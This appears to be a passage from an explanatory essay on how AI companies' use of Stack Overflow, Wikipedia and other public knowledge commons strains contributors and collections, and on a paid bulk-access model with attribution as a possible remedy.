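Contributors have objected when platforms profit from their work. *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, by the Community Data Science Collective, describes platform operators selling content to AI developers whose products may replace the contributors' work. In 2024, OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow to use the site's knowledge in OpenAI's models. In *Productivity gain, community strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) studied how Stack Overflow's users responded to the company's AI projects, after a strike by moderators and the vandalism of posts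 had made the split between users and the company obvious.

Public collections can lose money when AI companies use them. Noroozian and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that automated crawlers caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. They also explain that compensation is difficult because thousands of people build a commons, and often no single owner could accept payment for all of them. Collections can block crawlers, but this can also shut out researchers and web archives.

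*Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests that contributors who give up on public sites may share what they know in private Slack or Discord groups instead. That would add to the advantage of AI companies with large conversation logs of their own.

A public pool could charge companies for bulk access, keep reading free for individuals, and spend the money on moderators and servers. It would not have to price each contribution, but it would need many customers to avoid depending on one. It could also require attribution, as Stack Overflow already does. AI products that use its public data must credit the posts that most influenced an answer, according to Stack Overflow's *What could cause a society to collectively forget about an event?*. For the programmer, a link beside the assistant's answer would bring back some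 of the readers who used to vote, thank her and point out that her fix no longer works in version 3.
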